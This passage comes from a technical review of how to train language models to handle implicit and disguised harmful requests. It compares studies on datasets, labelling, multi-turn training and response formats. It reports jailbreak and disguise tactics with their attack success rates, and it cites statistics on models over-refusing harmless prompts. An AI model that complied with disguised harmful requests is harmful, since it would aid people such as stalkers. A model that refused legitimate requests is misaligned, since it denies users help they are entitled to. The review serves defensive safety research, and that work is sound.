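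They also trained the 70B model on these conversations mixed with 11,500 preference pairs from HH, and harmful answers fell only to 26.0%. Jiang and colleagues blame unclear and conflicting preferences, which is plausible because Chehbouni and colleagues found many of HH's preferred responses harmful. Adding the missing examples may therefore achieve much less if other training examples contradict them. Mixing in the HH pairs also halved the new conversations' share of the training data, which could explain part of the difference.

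### Training on harmless trick questions

If a model fails because it takes requests at face value, training it on harmless questions with a catch might also help. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Routine Compliance*. In one of their examples, a user asks whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that considers only the distance recommends walking, although the car has to be there.

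They adapted 72,000 trick questions from a Chinese online forum. For each question, a frozen copy of the model received a hint that explained the catch. The model in training wrote its own answer without seeing the hint, and learned to match the token probabilities that the frozen copy assigned at each point in that answer.

The next stage was safety fine-tuning on about 2,500 openly harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones on sensitive topics. A comparison model received the same safety fine-tuning but no training on the trick questions. The source of the safety data also contained categories of disguised requests, but these were left out, so neither model was trained to refuse them at this stage.

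Wang and colleagues did this with three open reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of disguised or multi-turn requests. The trick questions lowered the share of unsafe or controversial answers in all nine comparisons, by 12 percentage points on average. The largest drop was for Qwen3 8B on WildJailbreak, from 65% to 41%. Over-refusal rose by 0.8 to 2 points on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming.

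A shortage of implicit harmful requests is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the failures became less common without many such requests being added to the training data. A few of the 681 trick questions about safety may have been implicit harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the training without those 681 questions. They also ran each configuration only once. A bigger weakness is that they did not train a comparison model on 72,000 ordinary questions by the same method, so some of the gain may come from the extra training and not from the catches in the questions.

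A judge model read these models' written reasoning on 464 to 477 disguised requests per model. After safety fine-tuning, models trained with and without the trick questions correctly identified what the user was asking for about equally often, with differences between −1.9 and +1.1 points. But the models trained on trick questions were 14 to 16 points more likely to identify the request and also apply a safety rule before planning a harmful answer. The trick questions apparently had their main effect on what models did after identifying a request, although they were meant to help models see through misleading ones. This agrees with the o1 observation and with the results for the 62 prompts in *SafeDepth*, but written reasoning is not always a reliable record of how a model reached its answer.

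Stronger safety training left less room for the trick questions to help. Wang and colleagues also used a longer pipeline that taught models to check answers for safety and then rewarded safe answers. With this pipeline, the trick questions reduced the average share of unsafe or controversial answers only from 17.4% to 15.1%, and results got worse in two of the nine comparisons.

The pipeline's results give some support to the idea that missing examples cause the failures. Its data included prompts from WildJailbreak, and it reduced Qwen3 4B's failure rate on the WildJailbreak test set from 82% to 2.3%. On multi-turn dialogues, which its data did not cover, the failure rate fell less, from 63% to 17.4%. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a dialogue counts as a failure if any of its turns does.

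### Training on single requests and testing on conversations

In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the data fixed and changed how the model learned from it. They used 400 single-turn harmful requests, each with a safe response and a rejected one, and no multi-turn conversations. The safe responses were short refusals, with a median length of 14 words. If this data is enough to make a model safer in conversations, the lack of multi-turn examples matters less than the audit suggests.

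Ordinary SFT gives every token in a refusal the same weight. TRACE gives more weight to tokens that lead towards refusing. To find them, it compares the original model with a copy that has had its tendency to refuse removed. For each token *j*, it computes *r*ⱼ, the logarithm of the probability from the original model minus the logarithm of the probability from the copy. It then adds part of the score of what follows:

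*G*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + 0.5 *G*ⱼ₊₁

Suppose a refusal consists of "I" with *r* = 0.6 and "cannot" with *r* = 1.0. Then *G* is 1.0 for "cannot" and 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.1 for "I". "I" gets the larger weight because it starts the model toward refusing, even though "cannot" is the clearer sign of refusal.

TRACE selects up to ten positions in the rejected response where the model being trained favours the harmful text most strongly compared with the original model. It trains against the token at each position and against likely alternatives, so that the model does not switch to another wording. A separate penalty limits damage to the model's other abilities.

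Li and colleagues trained five open models and tested them on seven sets of multi-turn conversations, counting a conversation as a failure if any answer was harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B they also measured over-refusal on XSTest:

| Training on the 400 examples | Harmful success, mean of seven tests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.9% | 5.5% |
| SFT | 60.3% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 58.9% | 10.2% |
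| TRACE, weakest penalty | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| TRACE, default penalty | 27.1% | 17.2% |
| TRACE, strongest penalty | 23.6% | 47.5% |

SFT and DPO roughly doubled over-refusal and barely reduced harmful success in the conversations. TRACE with the weakest penalty had about the same over-refusal as SFT but about half its rate of harmful success, so at that setting the gain did not come only from refusing more often. The training method made a large difference for this model with the same 400 requests, so the content of the data was not the only limit.

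The exact numbers warrant caution. Li and colleagues chose their settings on Llama 3.1 8B using the same benchmarks they report, which may favour TRACE. The paper also seems to contain copying errors. All seven multi-turn results for the original Qwen 3.5 27B are identical to those for the original Llama 3.1 8B, and six of one competing method's seven results are the same for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The seven test sets include some very persistent attackers, and on the hardest set TRACE failed in 54% of conversations on average.

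Li and colleagues derive a condition under which the transfer should work. Suppose training reduces the probability of harmful tokens after a single request to a fraction *s* of its old value. Suppose also that a conversation with the same aim gives those tokens a probability within a factor *d* of the single request's, both before and after training. The probability in the conversation then falls to at most *sd*² of its old value. If *s* is 0.1 and *d* is 2, at most 40% remains. If *d* is 4, the limit is 160%, so the condition doesn't guarantee any improvement. The experiments don't measure *d*, and it will be small only if the model already treats the two contexts as having much the same aim, which is in doubt when the request is implicit.

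### How much multi-turn data is still needed

TRACE probably transfers best when the answer itself is recognisably harmful. Many different conversations can end in the same dangerous instructions, and a model that has learned not to write them is safer in all of them. But in the former partner's conversation, the answer would be ordinary advice on finding someone's address, which the user with the sister's invitation should get. Training against that answer can't teach the model to tell the two users apart. The model has to learn to do that from the earlier text, and 400 single requests with short refusals offer little practice at it.

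Jiang and colleagues found that spreading an openly harmful request over several turns changed little by itself, while concealing the aim mattered far more. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models that scored well on single requests also tended to score well in conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But one model ranked sixth on single requests and first in conversations, and another fell from third to eighth, so single-turn results are not a reliable substitute for multi-turn testing.

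Other evidence favours multi-turn training. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models that take images and text on 12,934 conversations, then used reinforcement learning on another 2,000. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score out of 100 rose from 24.7 to 64.9 in conversations and from 56.2 to 87.9 on single requests. The data, training method and amount of training all changed together, so we can't tell how much the conversations contributed. After training, the model still scored 23 points lower in conversations than on single requests.

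The amount of data needed may be small. In *TurnWise* (2026), synthetic conversations improved models' general multi-turn ability even when they made up less than 5% of the preference data. That result concerns ordinary chat and may not hold for refusals.

TRACE's comparisons don't show whether the missing examples cause the failures, because neither TRACE nor the competing methods used conversations as training data. In a fairer experiment, researchers would write each of 400 harmful aims both as a single request and as a conversation. They would then train on each version with both DPO and TRACE, and test the four models on unfamiliar kinds of conversation, including pairs like the former partner and the sister. If TRACE did equally well with either version of the data, a developer could rely mainly on single requests. If only the models trained on conversations could tell the paired users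 apart, the developer would need to write the missing conversations.

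## Producing implicit harmful requests and checking their labels

To fill the gap, a developer has to write a policy, choose categories of harm, collect or generate requests together with their context, check that each request still has a harmful aim, remove duplicates, and hold out whole types of request for testing. Checking the aim needs the most care, because a request that has become harmless but keeps a refusal as its target trains the model to refuse harmless requests.

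### Writing the policy and choosing the categories

The policy comes first because annotators can't label the former partner's conversation consistently until someone has decided what the model should do with it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a classifier that screens requests before they reach a chat model. The company fixed its policy before generating any of the 1.26 million training records. For each kind of harm, the policy lists the legitimate uses most easily confused with it and the words that tend to come up in both. Under arson, for example, it lists fire investigation as a legitimate use and "accelerant" as a shared word.

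Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also specified both restricted and permitted requests in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their policy on chemical weapons restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals and permits explanations of household chemicals. They consider the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal. A policy on finding people could likewise restrict help with locating someone who has cut off contact and permit help with locating someone who has sent an invitation. It would also need a rule for users who give no reason.

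Planning the data takes more than a list of harms, because the same harm can arise in very different kinds of request. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted the prompts in *OpenSafeIntent* by seven kinds of harm and six kinds of help, such as explanation, planning and troubleshooting. They took harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and had two models independently summarise each one's topic without its operational details. They kept only the prompts on which the models agreed, then generated new topics for combinations with few examples. For implicit requests, a developer could also sort by the audit's three stages at which harm can become visible. That gives 7 × 6 × 3 = 126 combinations and makes it easy to find any that have no examples.

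### Human writing, real use and generation by a model

People can write the requests, developers can select them from real conversations, or a model can generate them. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, compared public collections from all three sources with two sets that they generated themselves. Their figures show how much the source affects the content:

| Collection | Source | Largest category of harm | Requests with implied harm |
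|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Crowdworkers | Violence, 55% | 9% |
| WildChat | Real conversations with ChatGPT | Sexual content, 55% | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Mostly models | Violence, 67% | 24% |
| TRIDENT | A model | Violence, 28% | 31% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the two TRIDENT figures come from different versions of the data and the definition of implied harm is loose. Still, it suggests that requests written by people aren't necessarily implicit. The figure for real use may be too low, since filters for harmful conversations tend to miss those whose harm is hard to see.

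Real conversations are the best guide to how users write, but they are private and contain few examples of some harms. Sharma and colleagues collected their harmless requests from contractors and used no production data. Generated prompts are easy to produce and can cover any combination the developer chooses, but *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that they tend to be grammatically uniform and overly explicit. To avoid this, Astroware gives the generator a real prompt to match in length and tone, for both harmful and harmless requests, so that a classifier can't use the style to guess the label. The company also corrects for length, because models tend to write more than instructed.

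Some evidence suggests that generated text can stand in for real text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) had a model rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. A moderation classifier still flagged 184 of the rewritten posts, and tests on those 184 pairs found no significant difference between the real and rewritten posts. But the rewrites were meant to stay close to the original meaning, and the posts were not implicit requests.

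A developer can also combine sources. *STAR-1* (2025) pooled 529,816 harmful requests from 18 human-written, machine-generated and template-based collections. The pool included two test sets, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. A developer who trains a model on requests from a test set can no longer use them to test the model fairly.

Generated data needs one more check, because a generator sometimes refuses, and the refusal gets saved as a user's request. Astroware found a refusal in Swahili stored as a harmless prompt. Its filter had missed the refusal because it searched only for English phrases. The company now compares the meaning of each translated text with 16 stock refusals.

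### How often the aim survives

*HarmTransform* measured how often the harmful aim survives when a model turns an explicit request into an implicit one. It used the first 100 requests from Safe-RLHF, a collection of more than 10,000. Three agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each proposed how to revise a request and then responded to the others' proposals. The same model summarised the discussion, wrote the new request, and judged whether it still had the harmful aim of the original. Intent preservation is the share of requests that passed:

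| Method | Intent preservation |
|---|---|
| Single model | 0.77 |
| Single model with self-reflection | 0.37 |
| Three agents without discussion | 0.73 |
| Three agents with one round of discussion | 0.73 |

With 100 requests, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, so 0.73 and 0.77 are effectively tied. The fall to 0.37 with self-reflection is far too large to be chance. Perhaps a model that revises its own work to make it subtler tends to remove the harm altogether, though the experiment didn't test this. Discussion did not improve preservation, but it produced more requests that kept their aim and still got an answer (36%, against 24% for the single model). Developers need these requests most, because the model currently gets them wrong. Preservation reached 0.86 with six agents, but this was the best of several settings.

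The judge's figures may also be too favorable, because DeepSeek-V3 assessed its own writing. It also received the original request alongside the new one, while the chat model in training receives only the new one. A reader who knows that a question began as "Help me stalk my ex" may see stalking in a version that nobody else would find suspicious.

The paper trained no model on the rewritten requests. Whether they improve safety training, which is their stated purpose, is therefore untested there.

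Uppaal and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to generate the prompts in OpenSafeIntent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge them. Each group of prompts has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. The generator often made the ambiguous version too malicious or too harmless. The judge classified the intent of every prompt and sent failures back for correction one at a time, and the researchers discarded any group that still failed. Four people then reviewed the data and accepted the intent labels of 97.8% of the ambiguous prompts and all of the others. Only 115 groups remained, so these checks suit a test set better than a training set of many thousands.

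### From a lost aim to over-refusal

Rewriting a harmful request can remove its harmful aim. For example, "Help me stalk my ex" might become "How do people cope when an ex moves away?" If the developer keeps the original refusal as the training target, the model learns to refuse someone who wants comfort. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training links refusal to the harmless cues in harmful requests as well as the harmful ones. A request that has lost its harmful aim contains only harmless cues, so the model can only link the refusal to those.

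If a developer generates 10,000 requests and 73% keep their harmful aim, 7,300 are valid and 2,700 are invalid. A hypothetical judge that keeps 90% of the valid requests and mistakenly keeps 15% of the invalid ones would let 6,570 valid and 405 invalid requests into the training set.

| | Generated | Kept by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Aim preserved | 7,300 | 6,570 |
| Aim lost | 2,700 | 405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,975 |

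Without the judge, 2,700 requests would have the wrong label. With it, 405 do, or 5.8% of those that remain. In general, if a share *p* of the requests keep their aim and the judge keeps a share *a* of the valid and *b* of the invalid ones, the share of wrong labels afterwards is

(1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The same judge would leave 22% of the labels wrong at self-reflection's preservation rate of 0.37. A better generator therefore reduces label errors even with the same judge.

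The invented judge is probably more accurate than a real one would be. In *Paved with True Intents*, a model judged whether generated descriptions of a user's intent matched descriptions written by people. A domain expert checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 74%, while a second person agreed with the expert on 80%. The reported precision and recall imply that the model kept about 73% of the descriptions that the expert accepted and 25% of those that the expert rejected. At those rates, about 6,010 requests would remain in the example, and 675 of them (11%) would be invalid. This is only a rough guide, because the task was somewhat different and the sample was not random.

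The judge also wrongly discards valid requests, 730 of them in the first example. These are unlikely to be random, since a judge is more likely to miss a harmful aim when the request is very implicit. People should therefore read a sample of the discarded requests as well as the kept ones. If 5.8% of the kept requests were wrongly labelled, a random sample of 200 would contain about 12 wrong labels, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

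### Writing down the intent

A developer can ask annotators what the user seems to want based on the new version alone, which avoids showing the judge the original request. *Paved with True Intents* used this kind of annotation to build AIMS, a set of 1,275 prompts, each with a human-written intent and a harm label. The prompts come from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, and were chosen because a group of classifiers was unsure about them.

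Six students each saw only the prompt. They wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to obtain, without guessing at motives that the text didn't support, and rated the harm on a four-point scale. They could flag any prompt that was too ambiguous or they didn't want to label. The researchers removed 11.4% of the annotations, mostly because of these flags. The median annotation took 57 seconds.

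The new labels differed from the original ones for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% of all prompts changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The annotators also disagreed with one another on some prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 on the two-way label, but the new labels still seem to be better for training. The researchers trained otherwise identical classifiers on each set of labels and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of the prompts it flags that are harmful. Average F1 rose from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the new ones, and to 0.822 when the training data also included the written intents.

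This doesn't prove that writing down the intent made the labels more accurate. Every annotator did both tasks, so the improvement could have come simply from looking at difficult prompts again. A second group that labelled the same prompts without writing intents would have shown which explanation was right.

The evidence that written intents help a classifier learn is stronger. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B either to output only the label or to state the intent first. The label-only version had an F1 of 0.668 and the version that stated the intent had 0.750, measured on the two datasets also used to choose the learning rates. The second version could still state the intent correctly and get the label wrong. When a user asked whether the model was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities, it described the question correctly but labelled it harmful. A version trained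 with reinforcement learning gave almost the same description and the right label.

Synthetic intents differ from human ones, but the difference mattered less in training. On a measure of similarity in meaning, two people's descriptions of the same prompt scored 0.62 on average, while descriptions by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 against the human ones. The researchers tried 12 pairs of models, in which a large model wrote explanations and a smaller one learned from them. Human intents gave the best result in six pairs, synthetic intents in three, and leaving intents out in three. Synthetic intents may therefore be good enough for most of a large dataset, with people writing them for the difficult cases.

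All of this concerns classifiers that judge one prompt at a time, so a chat model trained on conversations may not benefit in the same way. The written intent is still useful for checking labels. If an annotator reads the new version of the stalking request and writes "find out where a former partner who cut off contact lives", the request has kept its harmful aim. If the annotator writes "get over a breakup", the developer can drop the request or give it a helpful answer.

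### Three kinds of diversity

Correctly labelled requests can still be too uniform to teach a model much. Wu, Mao and colleagues distinguish diversity in wording, harmful intent, and tactics for evading a model's safeguards. Their pipeline starts from 14 categories of harm and has an 8-billion-parameter model invent situations and users for each, then write requests those users might make. To measure the variety of intents, they sorted the requests into 100 finer categories and computed the entropy, which would be 6.64 bits if every category were equally common. Their set scored 6.21, and the six existing sets scored between 5.08 and 5.56.

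They then tested each kind of diversity by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on data that had less of it. For wording, they compared 3,000 varied requests with 3,000 in simpler vocabulary and 3,000 chosen for being similar to one another. GPT-4o mini scored the answers to harmful requests from seven test sets, and a request counted as successful only if its answer got the highest harm score. The average success rate was 27% without safety training, 19% with either of the less varied sets and 12% with the varied one. Rewriting the requests in simpler words may have removed some of their aims, but they did not rewrite the similar ones, so repetition alone probably makes safety training somewhat less effective.

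For intent, they trained one model on two of the 14 categories and another on all of them. The first did slightly better on its own two categories and worse on the rest. A developer therefore can't count on examples from one category, such as violence, to teach a model about another, such as stalking.

Diversity of tactics had the largest effect. Attack success averaged 37% without safety training, 20% and 24% after training on a single tactic, and 10% after training on a mixture. This comparison favours the mixture somewhat, because two of the seven tests used tactics that were also in it. None of the comparisons includes a separate refusal rate for harmless look-alikes, so some of the gains may have come from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

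The pipeline keeps a request only if the classifier Llama Guard 3 marks it as unsafe, so it also discards harmful requests that the classifier fails to recognise. This is a particular drawback for implicit requests. Comparing the written intent with the policy would be slower but wouldn't depend on what the classifier can recognise.

### Removing duplicates and holding out whole types

Wu, Mao and colleagues remove near-duplicates by measuring shared wording, as do Uppaal and colleagues. OpenSafeIntent uses Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and drops prompts that score above 0.7. One common version of the score doubles the length of that sequence and divides it by the total number of words in both texts. "How do I find out where she lives now?" and "How can I get her new address?" ask for the same thing but share only "how" and "I",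 so they score 2 × 2 / (9 + 7) = 0.25 and both would be kept. Measuring similarity in meaning would catch such pairs, but the developer should compare only conversations with the same label, as in the audit.

The developer also has to keep related requests together when dividing the data into training and test sets. Astroware puts a prompt, its harmless counterpart, and all its variants and translations in the same set. If the harmful version were in the training set and its counterpart in the test set, the classifier might score well only because it had memorized the topic.

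This prevents leaks, but the test still contains the same types of request as the training data, so an average score doesn't show how the model handles unfamiliar types. In the TRIDENT experiments, a model trained on one tactic gave the most harmful kind of answer to 49% of requests in a test that used another tactic, compared with 44% before any safety training.

To test how a model handles new types of request, a developer can leave one type out of training. With three types (requests that refer to an earlier turn, requests whose harm depends on the circumstances, and neutral questions with harmful answers), this takes three training runs, each tested on the type it left out. If harmful compliance on that type falls without a matching rise in over-refusal, the model has learned something more general than the format of its examples. The developer can then train the final model on all three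 types, but should still reserve some requests from a different author or generator for testing, since a model can also learn patterns specific to one generator.

### Access to the requests and the place of harmful answers

A collection of implicit harmful requests could help people bypass a model's safeguards, especially if the developer has selected requests that the model fails to refuse. It makes sense to limit access to those who write, check or train on the data, and to protect the generator's instructions, which anyone could use to produce more requests. Published policies are not always clear on access. The TRIDENT paper describes usage guidelines and structured access protocols, but also links to a public repository for its datasets. Annotators also need some protection, such as the simple opt-out in AIMS.

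Harmful answers are more dangerous than the requests, and SFT doesn't need them because each example pairs a request with a safe response. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) took a public set of about 5,000 harmful requests with detailed harmful answers, deleted the answers, and paired each request with a refusal. The judge doesn't need an answer either, since a short note on what the answer would enable is enough to decide the label.

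Preference training also requires a rejected response, and older datasets are a poor source of suitable pairs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) filtered 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH, and only 10,931 of them combined a safe preferred response with an unsafe rejected one. *Paved with True Intents* used preference training for a classifier without needing harmful answers, because the rejected text was a mistaken description of what the user wanted. A classifier that screens a chat model's answers does need examples of harmful ones, which Sharma and colleagues generated with a model that had no safety training.

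## Writing the safe response: refusal, explanation or partial help

Once a request has a reliable label, the developer still has to write the answer the model will learn to give. A flat refusal is the easiest to write, but it gives no help to a user with a legitimate purpose.

### Six kinds of target response

The former partner's conversation and the sister's both end with "How do I find out where she lives now?" A developer could pair them with any of these targets:

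| Target | Former partner who cut off contact | Sister who sent an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | "I can't help with that." | "Check her letter for a return address, or ask her when you reply." |
| Refusal with reasons | "I can't help with that. She moved and cut off contact, so a visit could frighten her." | The same helpful answer |
| Reasons without a refusal phrase | "She moved and cut off contact, so she probably doesn't want to see you. A visit could frighten her." | The same helpful answer |
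| Stated aim, then the answer | "You want the new address of a former partner who cut off contact. I can't help you find it." | "You want to visit your sister, who has invited you. Check her letter for a return address." |
| Clarifying question | "What do you need her address for?" | "Is there a return address on her letter?" |
| Safe completion | "I won't help find her address, because she has cut off contact. If you have court papers for her, the court can explain how to serve them. If you miss her, talking to a friend or counsellor may help." | The same helpful answer |

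Of the possible targets, only the safe completion immediately gives some help to a user with court papers. The clarifying question would eventually help that user too, but it would also let a stalker invent a reason. If the developer chooses to open the response by stating the aim, the sister's answer needs to state one too. Otherwise the model could learn to associate this kind of opening with requests it should refuse.

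### Leaving out the refusal phrase

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested several of these formats on the same harmful requests. They took 256 requests from an existing safety dataset and used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite every response as one short refusal followed by at least two sentences of reasons. They then made versions with only the refusal, with only the reasons, and with the refusal in the middle or at the end.

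They also varied how specific the reasons were. For a request about counterfeit money, the specific version began "Counterfeiting money is illegal", while the generic one referred to "this kind of behavior". They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instruction examples and fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A judge model then read the answers to two sets of openly harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and two sets of harmless requests with alarming words, XSTest and OKTest. It counted partial refusals and overcautious answers to harmless requests as over-refusal. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

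| Safe responses in training | Harmful compliance (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) | Over-refusal (XSTest, OKTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 61%, 59% |
| Refusal only | 3%, 2% | 52%, 56% |
| Reasons, then refusal | 2%, 4% | 40%, 46% |
| Reasons only | 2%, 6% | 29%, 40% |
| Reasons only, generic | 3%, 2% | 34%, 40% |
| Reasons only, specific | 4%, 5% | 20%, 28% |

Adding reasons after a refusal did not reduce over-refusal, but dropping the refusal did. One likely explanation is that a model writes from left to right, so it has already committed to refusing by the time it reaches the reasons. Specific reasons helped further, perhaps because the model has to work out what the request would lead to before it can write them.

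The gain came with a small increase in harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct, from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral 7B. On four harder sets, which included disguised requests, Llama's average compliance rate was 20% with reasons only, 21% with the refusal and reasons, and 25% with the refusal only. The reasons therefore seem to make a model somewhat safer as well.

Kim and Kim blame the refusal phrase, but two further tests suggest that much of the problem comes from using any fixed opening. In the first, they put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons in every safe response. The phrase has nothing to do with safety, yet over-refusal rose from 29% to 56% on XSTest and from 40% to 54% on OKTest, most of the way back to the rates with the refusal phrase. In the second, they kept the refusal but wrote it in 15 different ways, such as formal, concise and empathetic. Over-refusal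 was then 45% on both sets, lower than with one fixed phrase but higher than with none. A set of varied refusals, like the twenty in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, is therefore probably better than a single sentence but not a full solution.

A third test is less convincing. Kim and Kim added the refusal only to responses about one alarming word at a time, such as "shoot" or "money", and tested the model on 50 harmless requests containing each word. When they added it for "shoot", the model answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" requests, down from 88%. For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when they added the refusal for any of the other four words. Only 6 points of the drop, or three requests, are therefore specific to "money".

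The training data included no harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, which may be why over-refusal was so high throughout. Reasons-only responses might make less difference once a developer adds such requests. In the harmful requests, users also stated or disguised their aims within a single message, so the study included no case like the former partner's conversation.

A response without a refusal phrase can also be unclear. A user who reads that visiting a woman could frighten her may not realise that the model has declined to help. Moving the refusal to the end of the response avoids this but loses some of the improvement.

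### Stating the aim before answering

Intent-FT trains a model to write down what the user seems to want before answering. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, built the training data from 100 disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, each paired with a plain version. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3, used both versions to describe the aim behind the disguised request and write a safe response. The model being trained received only the disguised request and learned to produce the description and the response.

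The training data also includes 500 harmless requests in the same format. The descriptions never label a request as harmful or harmless, because a wrong label could lead the model to refuse a harmless request. Once the model is in use, the developer appends a marker to every request so that the model begins by describing the request's aim.

Yeo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 mini this way and tested them on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Before training, all three models refused every request in its plain form, but under the most effective attack on each, they gave fully harmful answers at least 90% of the time. After training, no attack succeeded more than 49% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, so these rates leave out answers that were partly harmful. In the worst case, 49% of Qwen's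 answers scored 10 and the mean score was 7.5, so the remaining answers must have averaged about 5.

On 250 XSTest prompts, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused less often than before training. Yeo and colleagues do not claim a reduction for Qwen. Additional ordinary safety fine-tuning raised refusals substantially. In one success, the model correctly understood a question about how to "smash" an exam as being about doing well. But Yeo and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and a model can decline without using one, as Kim and Kim's reasons-only models did, so the true over-refusal rates may be higher.

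Intent-FT also differs from ordinary safety fine-tuning both in including disguised requests in its training data and in training the model to state the aim of a request. Its advantage could therefore come from the disguised requests and not from stating the aim. Training on the same 100 requests with safe responses but no descriptions of the aim would separate the two effects.

There is some independent evidence that the descriptions are useful. When Yeo and colleagues gave them to the original models as extra context, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini resisted many attacks that had worked before. Qwen improved less. Only about 60 harmful examples were needed to get most of the protection.

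The teacher could get the correct aim from the plain version of the request. A real conversation about a former partner has no plain version, so an annotator would have to write the aim, as the students did for AIMS. The aim should be no more specific than the text allows. "You want your former partner's new address" is true of both a stalker and someone with court papers to serve, but "you want to stalk her" would falsely accuse the person with the court papers.

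### Reasoning about the consequences

A description of the aim may still omit the consequences of answering. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu and colleagues therefore trained models to reason about those consequences. Their dataset, CS-Chain-4k, has 4,000 prompts drawn from publicly available safety datasets and from their own generator of harmless requests with alarming wording. A Qwen3 reasoning model wrote five responses to each prompt, with reasoning about the likely consequences, and a classifier removed prompts for which none of the five was safe. This filter discards the prompts that the Qwen3 model handles worst, which is the drawback noted in the audit.

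They tested the trained models on CB-Bench, which has 150 groups of four requests. Each group covers the four cells of the earlier grid by pairing a neutral or alarming background sentence with a harmless or harmful question. GPT-4o wrote the requests and people filtered them. Below, harmful compliance means answering a harmful question that has a neutral background, and over-refusal means refusing a harmless question that has an alarming one.

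| Training data | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmful compliance | Qwen 2.5 7B: over-refusal | Mistral 7B: harmful compliance | Mistral 7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| Responses without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 20.0% | 51.3% |

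All three training sets use the same prompts, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. Including any reasoning lowered over-refusal a good deal but raised harmful compliance somewhat. Reasoning about consequences produced slightly less of both errors than general safety reasoning.

However, over-refusal doubled for Qwen and tripled for Mistral compared with the original models. This increase is not visible in the paper's combined score, which weights each error by how harmful or unhelpful the answers were and improved from 0.33 to 0.27 for Qwen. Wu and colleagues also say that the training reduces over-refusal on harmless inputs, but this is true in only one of four comparisons with the original models. Qwen answered 70.6% of harmless XSTest requests after training, up from 65.6%, while Mistral's share fell from 70.7% to 67.9%.

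CB-Bench also always puts the harm in the question, and the background changes only how the request sounds. By contrast, the former partner and the sister ask the same question, and whether an answer would do harm depends on the background. Training on CS-Chain-4k made Qwen rely more on the question and less on the background, according to an analysis of which words influenced the output. That helps on CB-Bench, but it might make a model worse at telling these two users apart. The experiments covered only English and open models, so they are weak evidence about larger commercial systems.

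### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) argues that training a model to either answer or refuse each request makes it brittle when the user's aim is hidden. In the paper's example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about setting off fireworks, but one sounds slightly more malicious. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained with refusals, refused that one and answered the other in full, although the details were equally dangerous in both cases. If the decision depends on a guess about intent, a small change in wording can move the model from full help to none.

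Their alternative is to train the model to judge what its answer would contain. The first stage is SFT. OpenAI adds the relevant part of its safety policy to a prompt and instructs a reasoning model to consult it. The model then chooses one of three responses:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, meaning general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not forbid it entirely
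- a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives, if even partial help would be unsafe.

A judge model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy text removed from the prompt, so the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which two reward models read the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score *s* from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. The other gives a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is

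*r* = *h* × *s*

With invented scores, three answers to the former partner's conversation might compare like this:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for finding her address | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The safe completion suggested earlier | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

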